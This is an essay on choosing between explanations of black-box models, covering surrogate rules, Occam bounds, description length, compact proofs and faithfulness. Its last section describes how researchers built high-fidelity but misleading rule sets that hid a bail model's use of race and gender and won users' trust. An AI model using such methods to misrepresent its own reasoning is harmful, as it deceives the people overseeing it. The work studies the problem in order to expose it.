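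If two observations in a group have different outputs but the same value on every feature of the subspace, no boxes can separate them, so CoBoT raises $k$ by one and rebuilds the surrogate. To illustrate the whole sequence, suppose a lender's model uses income, debt and age. $k$ starts at 2, and for every applicant LIME gives all three features positive scores, with income and debt scoring highest.

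| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age | Model's output | What CoBoT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 8 | 50 | approve | Creates a box for this applicant alone |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 45 | approve | Merges the two: income 55 to 60, debt 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 57 | 7 | 30 | refuse | Dissolves the approval box, leaving three single-case boxes |
| 4 | 57 | 7 | 48 | approve | Cannot tell applicant 4 from applicant 3, so raises $k$ to 3 and rebuilds |

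After applicant 3, CoBoT cannot rejoin the two approvals without using age, because the joint box would again contain the refusal. When age is included, the rebuilt surrogate has one approval box (income 55 to 60, debt 5 to 8, age 45 to 50) and one refusal box for applicant 3. The rules are longer, but there are two instead of three.

Raising $k$ doesn't help if CoBoT has already used every feature with a positive score and still can't separate two observations. The maintainers then have to change what they measure.

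The boxes never extend beyond observed values, so the surrogate gives no output for an applicant with an income of 70. Boxes in different groups may also overlap and give different outputs. Müller and colleagues see no problem in this, because the attribution indicates that the black box used different features in the two groups. But the overlap makes the surrogate harder to use by hand. Someone with a printed list of boxes needs a feature attribution for each new case to know which group applies, and LIME has to query the black box to produce one. CoBoT would therefore be of little help to the auditor whose bank has retired its model, unless the bank had stored attributions along with the decisions.

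### The abalone demonstration

Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on a small neural network that uses seven measurements to sort abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes. The network classified about 64% of the validation cases correctly.

CoBoT started with $k=3$ and never had to increase it. Of the 4,177 observations it processed, 187 (4.5%) triggered an update. The final surrogate has 20 boxes spread over 16 subspaces, and two of the boxes contain only one observation. Müller and colleagues measure the reduction as one minus the ratio of boxes to observations, which is about 99.5%.

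So on this task a surrogate could match the entire record and stay compact. But part of that compactness may come from LIME. With 20 boxes in 16 subspaces, at least 12 subspaces have only one box, so in those the list of important features alone determines the output. Müller and colleagues noticed that many sets of features occur with only one class. CoBoT asks LIME to explain the class that the network predicted, so the choice of features may already reveal that class.

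They offer much less evidence on the other two criteria, coherence and comprehensibility, which they name but do not measure. The ban on overlap within a group and the count of single-case boxes are relevant to internal coherence, but nobody compared the rules with what abalone farmers or biologists expect. The demonstration also involved no users, so it is unknown whether a person could follow the 20 boxes or use them to predict the network's output.

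### How much a surrogate has to fit

If usefulness may decide only between explanations that fit, the standard for fit matters a lot. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI* (2025), Müller, Toborek and colleagues set a stricter standard than in 2026 by also requiring sufficient predictive performance on unseen data, such as accuracy above a threshold that the user sets in advance. They tested surrogates on held-out cases, and the results varied with the attribution method. The 2026 framework drops the requirement for performance on unseen data and relies on the commitment to repair the surrogate when it fails.

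Without a test on unseen data, a surrogate can be adequate by memorising the record. If CoBoT gave each of the 4,177 abalone observations its own box, the surrogate would agree with every record but cover almost no new animals. Only a preference for compactness rules this out. Compactness therefore partly replaces the accuracy test used in 2025, which seems to make it more than a convenience.

A constructive empiricist can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen grants that virtues such as simplicity can guide scientists towards empirically adequate theories. He denies only that they indicate what is true of the unobservable parts of the world. Similarly, brevity could help an auditor find a surrogate that predicts new outputs, even if brevity is not evidence of how the black box reaches them. The demonstration offers some support for the claim about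 prediction, since 3,990 of the 4,177 observations already fitted the surrogate when they arrived.

Agreement with the record also depends on which observations the maintainers include in it. CoBoT rejects an observation if all its attribution scores are below zero. Constructive empiricism allows scientists to discard faulty measurements, but CoBoT may reject an observation whose output is good and whose attribution alone is unusable.

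Van Fraassen's own standard is much stricter than either version. Hricko stresses in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science* that it covers all actual observable phenomena, including those nobody will ever observe. One of van Fraassen's examples is the number of bacteria in an Antarctic colony millions of years before humans existed. Hricko thinks scientists can't work towards fitting such phenomena and prefers a standard that covers whatever people observe in the past, present or future. The 2026 framework's standard is weaker than Hricko's at any given moment, because it covers only the observations recorded so far.

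A weaker standard creates an incentive to avoid new evidence. Hricko discusses an objection by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who imagines an archaeologist with a theory that fits every Etruscan urn found so far. Only one unexcavated site might contain more urns. If the archaeologist's main aim is to fit the observed urns, the safest course is to destroy the site. An auditor whose surrogate fits every observation so far has a similar reason to stop querying the model. The 2026 framework requires maintainers to incorporate new observations, some of which can come from questions put through the interfaces, but none of its five components requires anyone to look for cases the surrogate gets wrong. Hricko's remedy for science, which would also work for audits, is to make new observation an aim in its own right.

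Even van Fraassen's stronger standard leaves a gap when the black box is a model because, as Hricko points out, it covers only actual phenomena. If nobody ever submits the record of an approved applicant with the district changed to S, there is no actual output for that case, so rule A doesn't have to get it right. Yet an applicant who wants advice needs to know about such cases. A standard that also covered possible queries, which Hricko calls modal empirical adequacy, would exclude A, but an auditor with only the old log could not check whether a rule met it.

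### Whether "useful" licenses any choice

Suppose the bank must choose between A and B after it has retired the model. Both fit the log and have one condition each. The bank prefers A because it sounds reasonable and will not attract a regulator's attention. In both versions of their account, Müller and colleagues say it is rational to choose between adequate theories solely by their usefulness, whatever that may involve for the person choosing. Taken literally, this permits the bank to choose A because it hides the role of the district.

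The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a similar objection to van Fraassen's account of explanation. They argue that the account lets anything count as an explanation unless it is constrained further. But if van Fraassen adds constraints that prevent this, he has to admit that theories have an objective virtue besides saving the phenomena, which he wanted to avoid.

One reply is that an explanation must fit the record before its usefulness can count, and while the model is still running, a single query can rule out A. The bank would also have to document why it preferred A, and an outsider could object. However, neither restraint settles the choice between A and B once the model is gone, and documenting a bad reason exposes it but doesn't stop the bank from relying on it.

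Van Fraassen's own treatment of context provides a stronger reply. Explanations often imply a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and he holds that such claims are true or false only once the context settles what stays the same. Rule A suggests to a refused applicant from S that the model would have approved them with an income of 45. If the applicant imagines being a typical person with that income, the claim is true of the log, where everyone who earns that much lives in N. But an applicant who plans to ask for a raise and stay at the same address is holding the district fixed, and the claim is then false if the model uses only the district. So once someone states who the explanation is for and what that person wants to do with it, whether it serves them is a matter of fact.

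This reply answers the charge that anything goes. But judging A by an output that the model never produced goes beyond A's fit with actual phenomena, so part of Kitcher and Salmon's other point stands. The judgment is still a claim about outputs, and a constructive empiricist could make it without any view about the model's hidden reasoning.

How far usefulness can settle a tie depends on whether the surrogates agree on every possible input or only on the logged cases. When they agree on every possible input, as B and the longer rule do, choosing the more convenient one can't lead anyone to a wrong prediction, though the longer rule could still mislead a reader who took its mention of income as a sign that income matters. With A and B, the auditor would need to know what the model does with high earners from S to tell which rule would help the applicant, and the log contains no such person.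 The auditor can honestly choose the rule that is easier to read, but can't claim that it is more useful to someone who will act on it. It would be safer to give the applicant both rules and say that they fit the log equally well.

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright criticize the view from the opposite side, asking why adequacy should come first at all. They argue that people accept a theory for a purpose, and that many purposes don't require it to get most of the observable facts right. They compare the demand for adequacy to buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread, when a bread knife is cheaper and cuts better. By this reasoning, a surrogate with three rules and a fidelity of 98% might be a better tool for training new loan officers than an exact one with forty rules.

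Van Fraassen's account allows this, since acceptance comes in degrees and a scientist can accept a theory with reservations. The all-or-nothing standard of Müller and colleagues is less flexible, but a designer could use their interfaces to get round it. The trainees would see a simplified answer, with the exact surrogate kept underneath so that anyone who doubts the answer can trace it back to the observations.

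Müller and colleagues can also exclude A by requiring the surrogate to fit feature attributions as well as outputs. If the bank had stored attributions that gave all the weight to the district, A would no longer fit the record. But in their 2025 account they call faithfulness itself a pragmatic virtue, and in 2026 they also treat the extra measurements as a pragmatic addition. A bank that saw no use in the measurements could leave them out and still claim to have an adequate theory of its model.

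## The view that simplicity and coherence are signs of a true explanation

If the bank prefers A only because it is convenient, that preference is no reason to believe A. But some philosophers and computer scientists think that simplicity and coherence are truth-conducive, meaning that an explanation with these properties is more likely to be true than a rival without them. If they are right, an auditor who has only the old log could learn something about how the model works by comparing the candidate explanations.

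### Formulas for the virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take this view in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. They draw on four philosophical accounts of good explanation and distinguish virtues, which reliably indicate truth, from values, which are properties researchers happen to prefer. They count simplicity and unification as virtues, while Zukerman, following van Fraassen, classes both as pragmatic.

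They give formulas for most of the virtues. Let $E$ be the explanation, $x_T$ the observations it was built to fit, $x_{T,i}$ one of those observations, $x_I$ later observations, and $B$ the background theory.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy}(E)&=P(x_T\mid E)\\
\text{co-explanation}(E)&=\log\frac{P(x_T\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i}\mid E)}\\
\text{description length}(E)&=\lvert E\rvert_B\\
hv(E)&=\log \text{accuracy}(E)-k(E)\\
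\text{fruitfulness}(E)&=P(x_I\mid E)
\end{aligned}$$

Accuracy is the probability of the observations given the explanation. Co-explanation is the part of that accuracy that comes from linking observations together. Description length here assumes a reader who already knows the background theory. In the fourth formula, $k$ measures complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise $hv$.

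Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose an auditor thinks the model goes by district but doesn't know which district it approves, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Each of the 1,000 logged decisions then has a probability of 1/2 on its own. All 1,000 together also have a probability of 1/2, because the first decision determines the rest. In bits, the co-explanation is $-1-(-1{,}000)=999$. Rule B specifies the district and gives every decision a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is 0. B is still the better hypothesis, because its accuracy is 1 and the vague hypothesis has an accuracy of 1/2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention conspiracy theories as a warning, since they link a great many facts but sacrifice simplicity.

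Applied to the log, most of the formulas fail to separate the three surrogates.

| Virtue | Rule A | Rule B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description length | 10 bits | 10 bits | 204 or 240 bits, depending on the code |
| Hard to vary | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it needs every condition |
| Fruitfulness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The hard-to-vary test eliminates the longer version of B that also checks income, because deleting its first income condition shortens it without changing any decision. But the formula accepts the repaired version of A, with its exception for applicant 1,001. Deleting the exception makes the rule contradict the record, so its accuracy falls to 0 and $hv$ to minus infinity. The formula therefore treats the exception as essential, although the idea behind the criterion is that a good explanation should be difficult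 to patch.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote their framework for explanations that trace a causal chain through real parts of a network. Someone who uses a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs doesn't claim to trace such a chain unless they read the surrogate as a description of the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue at length that the virtues indicate truth, and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for that argument. Probability theory offers two arguments that are more direct.

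### Perfect fit leaves the decision to the prior

Bayes' rule says how observations $x$ should change the odds between two explanations:

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(C\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid C)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(C)}$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of the likelihoods, the probabilities that each explanation gives to the observations. A and C both give the logged decisions a probability of 1, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Any preference between explanations that fit perfectly comes entirely from their priors, the probabilities they had before anyone looked at the log. The realist therefore has to show that simple and coherent explanations deserve higher priors.

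There is a good case for treating coherence with prior beliefs as a sign of truth when those beliefs rest on experience. Suppose that 90% of lenders' models of this type use income and 10% use district. The odds are then 9 to 1 for A over B, and the log doesn't change them because both explanations fit it equally well. An auditor who chooses A in such situations will usually be right, even though this bank's model uses the district.

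A separate argument for internal coherence is that an ad hoc repair is improbable, because it has to be exactly the right repair out of many. B predicted the refusal of the newcomer from S, while A fits the refusal only with an exception for that one applicant. Even if every income-based model made exactly one exception at random among 1,001 applicants, the chance of its falling on this applicant would be 1 in 1,001. The odds of 9 to 1 for income therefore become odds of about 111 to 1 against it.

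The argument for simplicity is weaker. There are about $10^{60}$ strings of 200 bits and only 1,024 strings of 10 bits. The probabilities of all the rules can't add up to more than 1, so the average 200-bit rule must have a tiny prior. This holds only on average, so C can have a higher prior than any short rule if the bank's old manual describes twelve rules on debt, age and job length.

Simplicity can also enter through the likelihood when the candidates are families of rules with adjustable thresholds. Suppose that one of 32 possible income thresholds fits the log, as do four of the 1,024 settings in a more flexible family. If all settings within a family are equally likely beforehand, the log has a probability of 1/32 under the first family and 1/256 under the second, a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of the simpler family. This advantage depends on how the auditor spreads belief over the settings,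 which is again a prior, and it disappears when the auditor compares two specific rules that fit the log, because both then have a likelihood of 1.

### The Occam bound

The second argument doesn't need prior probabilities for what the model does. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that an efficient method for finding a nearly minimal hypothesis that fits the observations also learns to predict efficiently. The same reasoning gives each rule that fits a guarantee that depends on the rule's length in bits.

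1. Before looking at the log, fix a code for writing down rules in which no rule's string is the beginning of another's. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls this a prefix-free description language. If rule $h$ takes $b_h$ bits, the sum of $2^{-b_h}$ over all rules is at most 1.
2. Consider a bad rule, one that disagrees with the black box on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The chance that it matches $m$ independent cases is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
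3. For a rule of $b$ bits, set $\varepsilon=(b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/m$. The chance that a bad rule of this length matches all the cases is then at most $\delta\,2^{-b}$.
4. Add up these chances over all rules. By step 1 the total is at most $\delta$.

So with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every rule that matches all $m$ cases satisfies

$$\text{error}\le\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For 1,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, a 10-bit rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most about 1.0%. The bound rises to about 14.2% for a 200-bit rule and 14.4% for List C, which takes 204 bits in the shorter of its two codes.

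The bound therefore gives a limited reason to prefer A to C. The 14% is an upper bound on C's error rate, not an estimate of it, and C may be right about every applicant. C's bound is higher because the log does less to rule out the possibility that a list this long fits by luck. With 10,000 logged decisions, C's bound would fall to 1.4%, so the penalty for length shrinks as the evidence grows.

A and B have the same length and the same guarantee, so the bound gives no reason to prefer either, but it limits how often they disagree. The guarantee covers all rules at once, so it holds for both A and B. If each errs on at most 1.0% of applicants, they disagree on at most 2.0%, so high earners from S must be rare among the people who usually apply.

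That bound covers only applicants from the same source as those in the log. It does not cover applicants at a new branch in a wealthy part of S, or cases the auditor makes up by changing the district on old records. It also concerns only outputs, not mechanism. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* lists two further conditions of this kind of learning theory: the samples must be free of noise, and they must be independent draws from one distribution. Real loan applications may not be independent, for instance if a local employer closes and its staff all apply in the same week.

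An auditor can also get a guarantee without appealing to simplicity. Suppose they set aside 500 of the logged applicants, write a long list from the other 500, and find that it matches every applicant they set aside. With 95% confidence, the list's error is at most $\ln(20)/500$, or about 0.6%, whatever its length. This is better than the guarantee for A from the whole log. Length matters in the Occam bound because the auditor uses the same cases to find the rule and to check it.

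### Does the bound justify a preference for simplicity?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations, other things being equal. If the set of candidate explanations is too large, some wrong ones will fit by chance, and the members of a small set all have short descriptions. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that results like this come closer than one might expect to justifying the razor mathematically, insofar as it favours short hypotheses.

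*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) objects that the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, though sound, doesn't address the classic situation, in which one has to choose between a simple and a complex hypothesis that fit the data equally well. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also disputes that such results prove the razor. One reason for doubt is that the proof above uses the length of each string, regardless of whether the rule looks simple to anyone. An auditor who had assigned C a string of 10 bits before seeing the log would have the same 1.0% guarantee for C as for A.

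Sterkenburg (2023) defends a qualified justification for preferring simplicity in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. His 2026 follow-up, which has the same main title, extends it to methods that give up some fit for simplicity. His argument is a means-ends one. He recommends simplicity as a way to reach a goal of learning and does not assume that the world is simple. He also discusses a difficulty he calls model-relativity. The guarantees of statistical learning theory are relative to the set of hypotheses the learner starts with, so it is hard to justify a preference for simplicity without already assuming something in its favour.

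The loan example shows how much depends on the code. With 1,000 cases, the two codes used earlier for lists C and D give these guarantees:

| Code | List C | List D |
|---|---|---|
| Names the feature in each condition | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Lists the features once at the start | 14.4% | 15.3% |

D has the better guarantee under the first code, and C has it under the second. The tie between A and B also depends on the code. A code that uses 1 bit for income and 7 for district would make A 7 bits long and B 13.

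One proposed remedy is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant, because one can always add a program that translates between them. But the constant can run to thousands of bits, far more than the difference between A and C. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure of simplicity is suitable for interpretability.

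A better defence is to base the code on experience. An efficient code gives shorter strings to more common things, so a code based on experience of lenders' models would give a type of rule with probability $p$ about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Shorter rules would then be more probable, which would make simplicity a sign of truth, but, like coherence with prior beliefs, it would depend on experience for that status.

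### Description length for the features of a language model

Researchers have tried using description length to judge explanations of what happens inside neural networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's internal activations as a combination of items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and they usually train the autoencoder to use only a few at a time, a property called sparsity. Maximising sparsity alone would favour a dictionary with a separate feature for every text, which would explain nothing.

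Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to minimise the description length instead. They imagine sending the activations to a friend. For each active feature, the sender has to say which feature it is and how strong it is, which takes roughly

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits}$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $D$ the size of the dictionary and $B$ the number of bits for each strength. An existing autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has about 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each strength, that comes to 1,405 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). Sending all 768 raw activations would take 5,376 bits.

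Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the extreme with one entry per text, but their formula gives about 2,006. The higher number comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. With the correct number, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but its advantage over the sparse extreme is much smaller than published. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the comparison also favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction loses some information and the other two lose none.

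Choosing features by description length can give a different result from choosing them by sparsity. Suppose half of all texts are in French, half are legal, and the two properties are independent. A dictionary could have two features, "French" and "legal", or three features that never occur together, "French legal text", "other French text" and "other legal text". The second dictionary is sparser, with an average of 0.75 active features compared with 1. But specifying which of its features are present takes about 2.43 bits, compared with 2 bits for the first. If French texts were always legal and legal texts always French, the combined feature would give the shorter description. Description length can therefore be used to decide when to split a concept, whereas sparsity always favours splitting it.

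Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared versions with the same reconstruction error. The version with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser versions had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and the features of denser versions were small fragments.

This is the kind of tie the auditor faces, and choosing the shortest description breaks it in favour of the features that look most sensible. But nobody knows the true features of a handwritten digit, so the result doesn't show that the shortest description was the true one. Ayonrinde and colleagues say they do not guarantee that an autoencoder's features are the true factors behind the data. In their 2025 review, Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit the method with reducing unwanted splitting and giving a principled choice of dictionary size.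 They add that some features may have little effect on the network's output, and that nobody has yet found a way to ensure that the chosen features are the ones that matter causally.

### Proof length as a test of rival accounts

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) connects an explanation's brevity with its truth more directly, in small networks. It turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. Running every input would prove this without any understanding of the network, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to skip most of that computation.

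"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Its explanation is that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. The paper presents 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees.

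| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Use the division of the network into three paths | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without one shortcut based on the explanation | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

Shorter proofs needed more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. Among short proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the simplified account described more closely. A proof's length is informative only alongside the guarantee it gives, because a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short and requires no understanding.

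This method is relevant to a dispute about how small neural networks combine reorderings. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one after another always gives the same result as a single reordering, so mathematicians call the system a group. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that networks trained on this task represent each reordering as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network and found no such matrices in the weights. In their account, the network sorts reorderings into blocks called cosets, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4, and each hidden unit helps to decide whether the answer lies in a particular block. The researchers found that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own equally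 well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third account that combines the two. In this account, the matrices shuffle a small set of learned vectors, and this shuffling produces the blocks. To test an account, they used a program that builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. The program calculates the right answer's margin over the other answers in the idealised network, and how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right too.

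Wu and colleagues tested both accounts on 100 networks. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% every time. The combined account gave 50.4% on average, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Computing the combined account's guarantee took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the combined account in specific ways. For the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

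The combined account also explained why the networks learned one set of matrices far more often than another of the same size. This had puzzled the earlier researchers, because sets of the same size should be equally easy to learn. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 hidden units for the set learned more often and at least 100 for the other. A realist would expect a true explanation to unify two other accounts and explain an old anomaly, as this one does.

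The 0% result is weaker evidence against the coset account than it appears. Wu and colleagues warn that a poor guarantee may come from a clumsy translation of the account into a proof, and they note that the coset account makes correct observations about individual units. They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account on a network for which that account can't be right, and the results went in the same direction. A tight guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an account, but a loose one doesn't settle whether the account is right.

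The program needs the network's weights, so the bank's auditor could not use it. Its success is also better evidence for testing explanations against the mechanism than for preferring explanations simply because they are short. The program may work only on small networks. Gross and colleagues found that, in the worst case, small unexplained errors can add up until the guarantee is worthless. In 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi called compact proofs a promising approach but reported that nobody knew how to scale them to much larger models.

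### Simple accounts that fail on new data

An explanation's brevity can help identify a network's mechanism only if that mechanism is fairly simple. In the group networks, training favoured the smaller circuit. But a large network can carry out complicated procedures, and methods that begin by simplifying it may discard important parts.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers trained to match brackets. They compressed the vectors that determine where the network attends. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The compressed vectors seem to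 have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions.

A different simplification, which directed all attention to a single position, matched the original network on every test except brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. It too fails as an explanation, because a user relying on it would expect the network to succeed on cases that it gets wrong.

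They repeated the compression on networks that predict the next character of Java code. The compressed networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case came from simplifying a single component that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java code with deeper nesting, so simplification does not always fail on new data.

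*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a possible reason. In one small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping only the two strongest components of its internal representation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four components. A short explanation would naturally keep the strongest components, but the network may need the weaker ones for unusual cases.

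These results show that an explanation can be simple, fit familiar cases almost perfectly and still miss part of the mechanism. They don't contradict the Occam bound, which doesn't cover cases from a different source. They also don't test Occam's razor directly, because Friedman and colleagues compared simplified networks with the originals, not with longer explanations that fitted equally well.

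Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as a reason for stricter criteria. They rank fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and they give the highest ratings to methods that test predictions on new cases chosen to be difficult.

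## The view that faithfulness should decide, and users' preferences should not

If the auditor let loan officers choose between A and B, they would probably pick A, even if the model uses only the district, which would make A unfaithful. Some researchers conclude that faithfulness should decide which explanation counts as correct, and that users' preferences should have no influence. When nobody can establish which explanation is faithful, these researchers would rather avoid choosing than let preferences decide.

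### How asking users selects for persuasion

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which they define as how convincing an explanation is to people. One of their examples is a program trained on human-written justifications to write a sentence justifying each output of a model. Its sentences will sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to what the model did. If a judge mistakes such a sentence for the model's reasoning when it predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the error has legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that setting.

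Some who hold this view want tests of faithfulness to leave out human judgements of quality, because a person who could recognise the faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation.

They also exclude evidence that users make better decisions with an explanation, and they defend this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to what the model used. A pragmatist could reply that these users got what they needed, which is true if they only wanted to know when to rely on the model. But the highlights wouldn't help a judge who has to give a defendant the reasons for a decision.

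Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, describes how a field could drift towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. Researchers test their methods on users, publish the ones that score best, and build the next methods on those. If people give higher scores to explanations that match their expectations, each round favours explanations that match a little better, even if nobody knows which property raised the scores. Herman offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

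Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it has the highest fidelity possible for its type, and persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit the user. On this definition, shortening an explanation is usually a persuasive step, so compactness is open to the same suspicion as coherence with prior beliefs. One of Herman's remedies is to keep the steps apart. A researcher could first fit a decision tree 40 questions deep and only then cut it to ten, so that others can see what the cut removed. The other is to write the user's expectations into the objective as an explicit penalty:

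$$C\sum_i\big(u(x_i)-s(x_i)\big)^2$$

Here $u(x_i)$ is the output the user expects for case $x_i$, $s(x_i)$ is the surrogate's output, and $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation.

In the loan example, such a term needs very little weight to break the tie. Suppose the bank has retired the model, and loan officers say they would expect it to approve ten imaginary high earners from S. Rule A has no penalty and rule B has a penalty of $10C$. Both rules fit the log perfectly, so A scores better for any $C$ above zero, even one too small for the officers' expectations to outweigh a single observation.

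Separating the steps wouldn't help here, because A and B both have perfect fidelity, so both are descriptive in Herman's sense. Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness does distinguish A from B, but they found no standard definition of it, only assumptions behind the existing tests. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Rule B and the longer rule that also checks income are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a strictly faithful explanation, since every simplification loses information. They ask for a graded measure, which could show that an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model or kind of input.

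### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether explanations with nearly equal fidelity could change people's minds about the same model. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 some familiarity. The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each.

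The students first marked which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, and which it should leave out. They objected most clearly to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that deliberately went against these preferences. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students most wanted, and predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants in a held-out test set. They wrote it as a set of nested if-then rules so that they could show it to some participants and find out what they thought of the model itself.

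To explain this model, they adapted MUSE, a method that builds nested rules to imitate a black box. They removed every candidate condition that mentioned a prohibited feature and added a reward for each wanted feature that appeared in the rules. They produced three rule sets by changing which features were prohibited and which were wanted.

In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the three rule sets, chosen at random. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, then asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

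| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rule set 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rule set 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rule set 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the gap between 70% and 88% is only one or two students and is weak evidence about the effect of adding wanted features. Leaving out race and gender had a much larger effect. About 2 of the 21 students who saw those features trusted the model, compared with 15 or 16 of the 20 who did not see them. The students also cited mainly race and gender in their written reasons.

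The participants were students, not judges, and the researchers set out to mislead them. Ordinary methods may not mislead users by accident. But the two changes to MUSE are only a strict way of preferring explanations that agree with users' beliefs. An honest designer who surveyed users and scored rule sets for coherence with their answers would also prefer rule set 3 to rule set 2, although rule set 2's fidelity is 0.7 percentage points higher. Even rule set 2 isn't fully faithful, because it mentions the jail and court record, which the model ignores.

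This is the choice between rules A and B with real data. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity, and their proof has the same structure as the loan log, with an acceptable feature that always matches an objectionable one. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so a second theorem covers approximate cases. A misleading explanation exists whenever

$$L+2r+a\le\tau$$

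where $L$ is the share of cases on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the black box. The term $r$ is the disagreement between the black box and the closest model built from acceptable features, and $a$ is the fidelity lost by explaining that second model with acceptable features only. Users tolerate disagreement up to $\tau$. If $L$ and $r$ are both 1% and $a$ is 0.5%, a misleading explanation with at least 96.5% fidelity exists. The term $r$ is small when other features reveal the objectionable one, as a postcode can reveal race.

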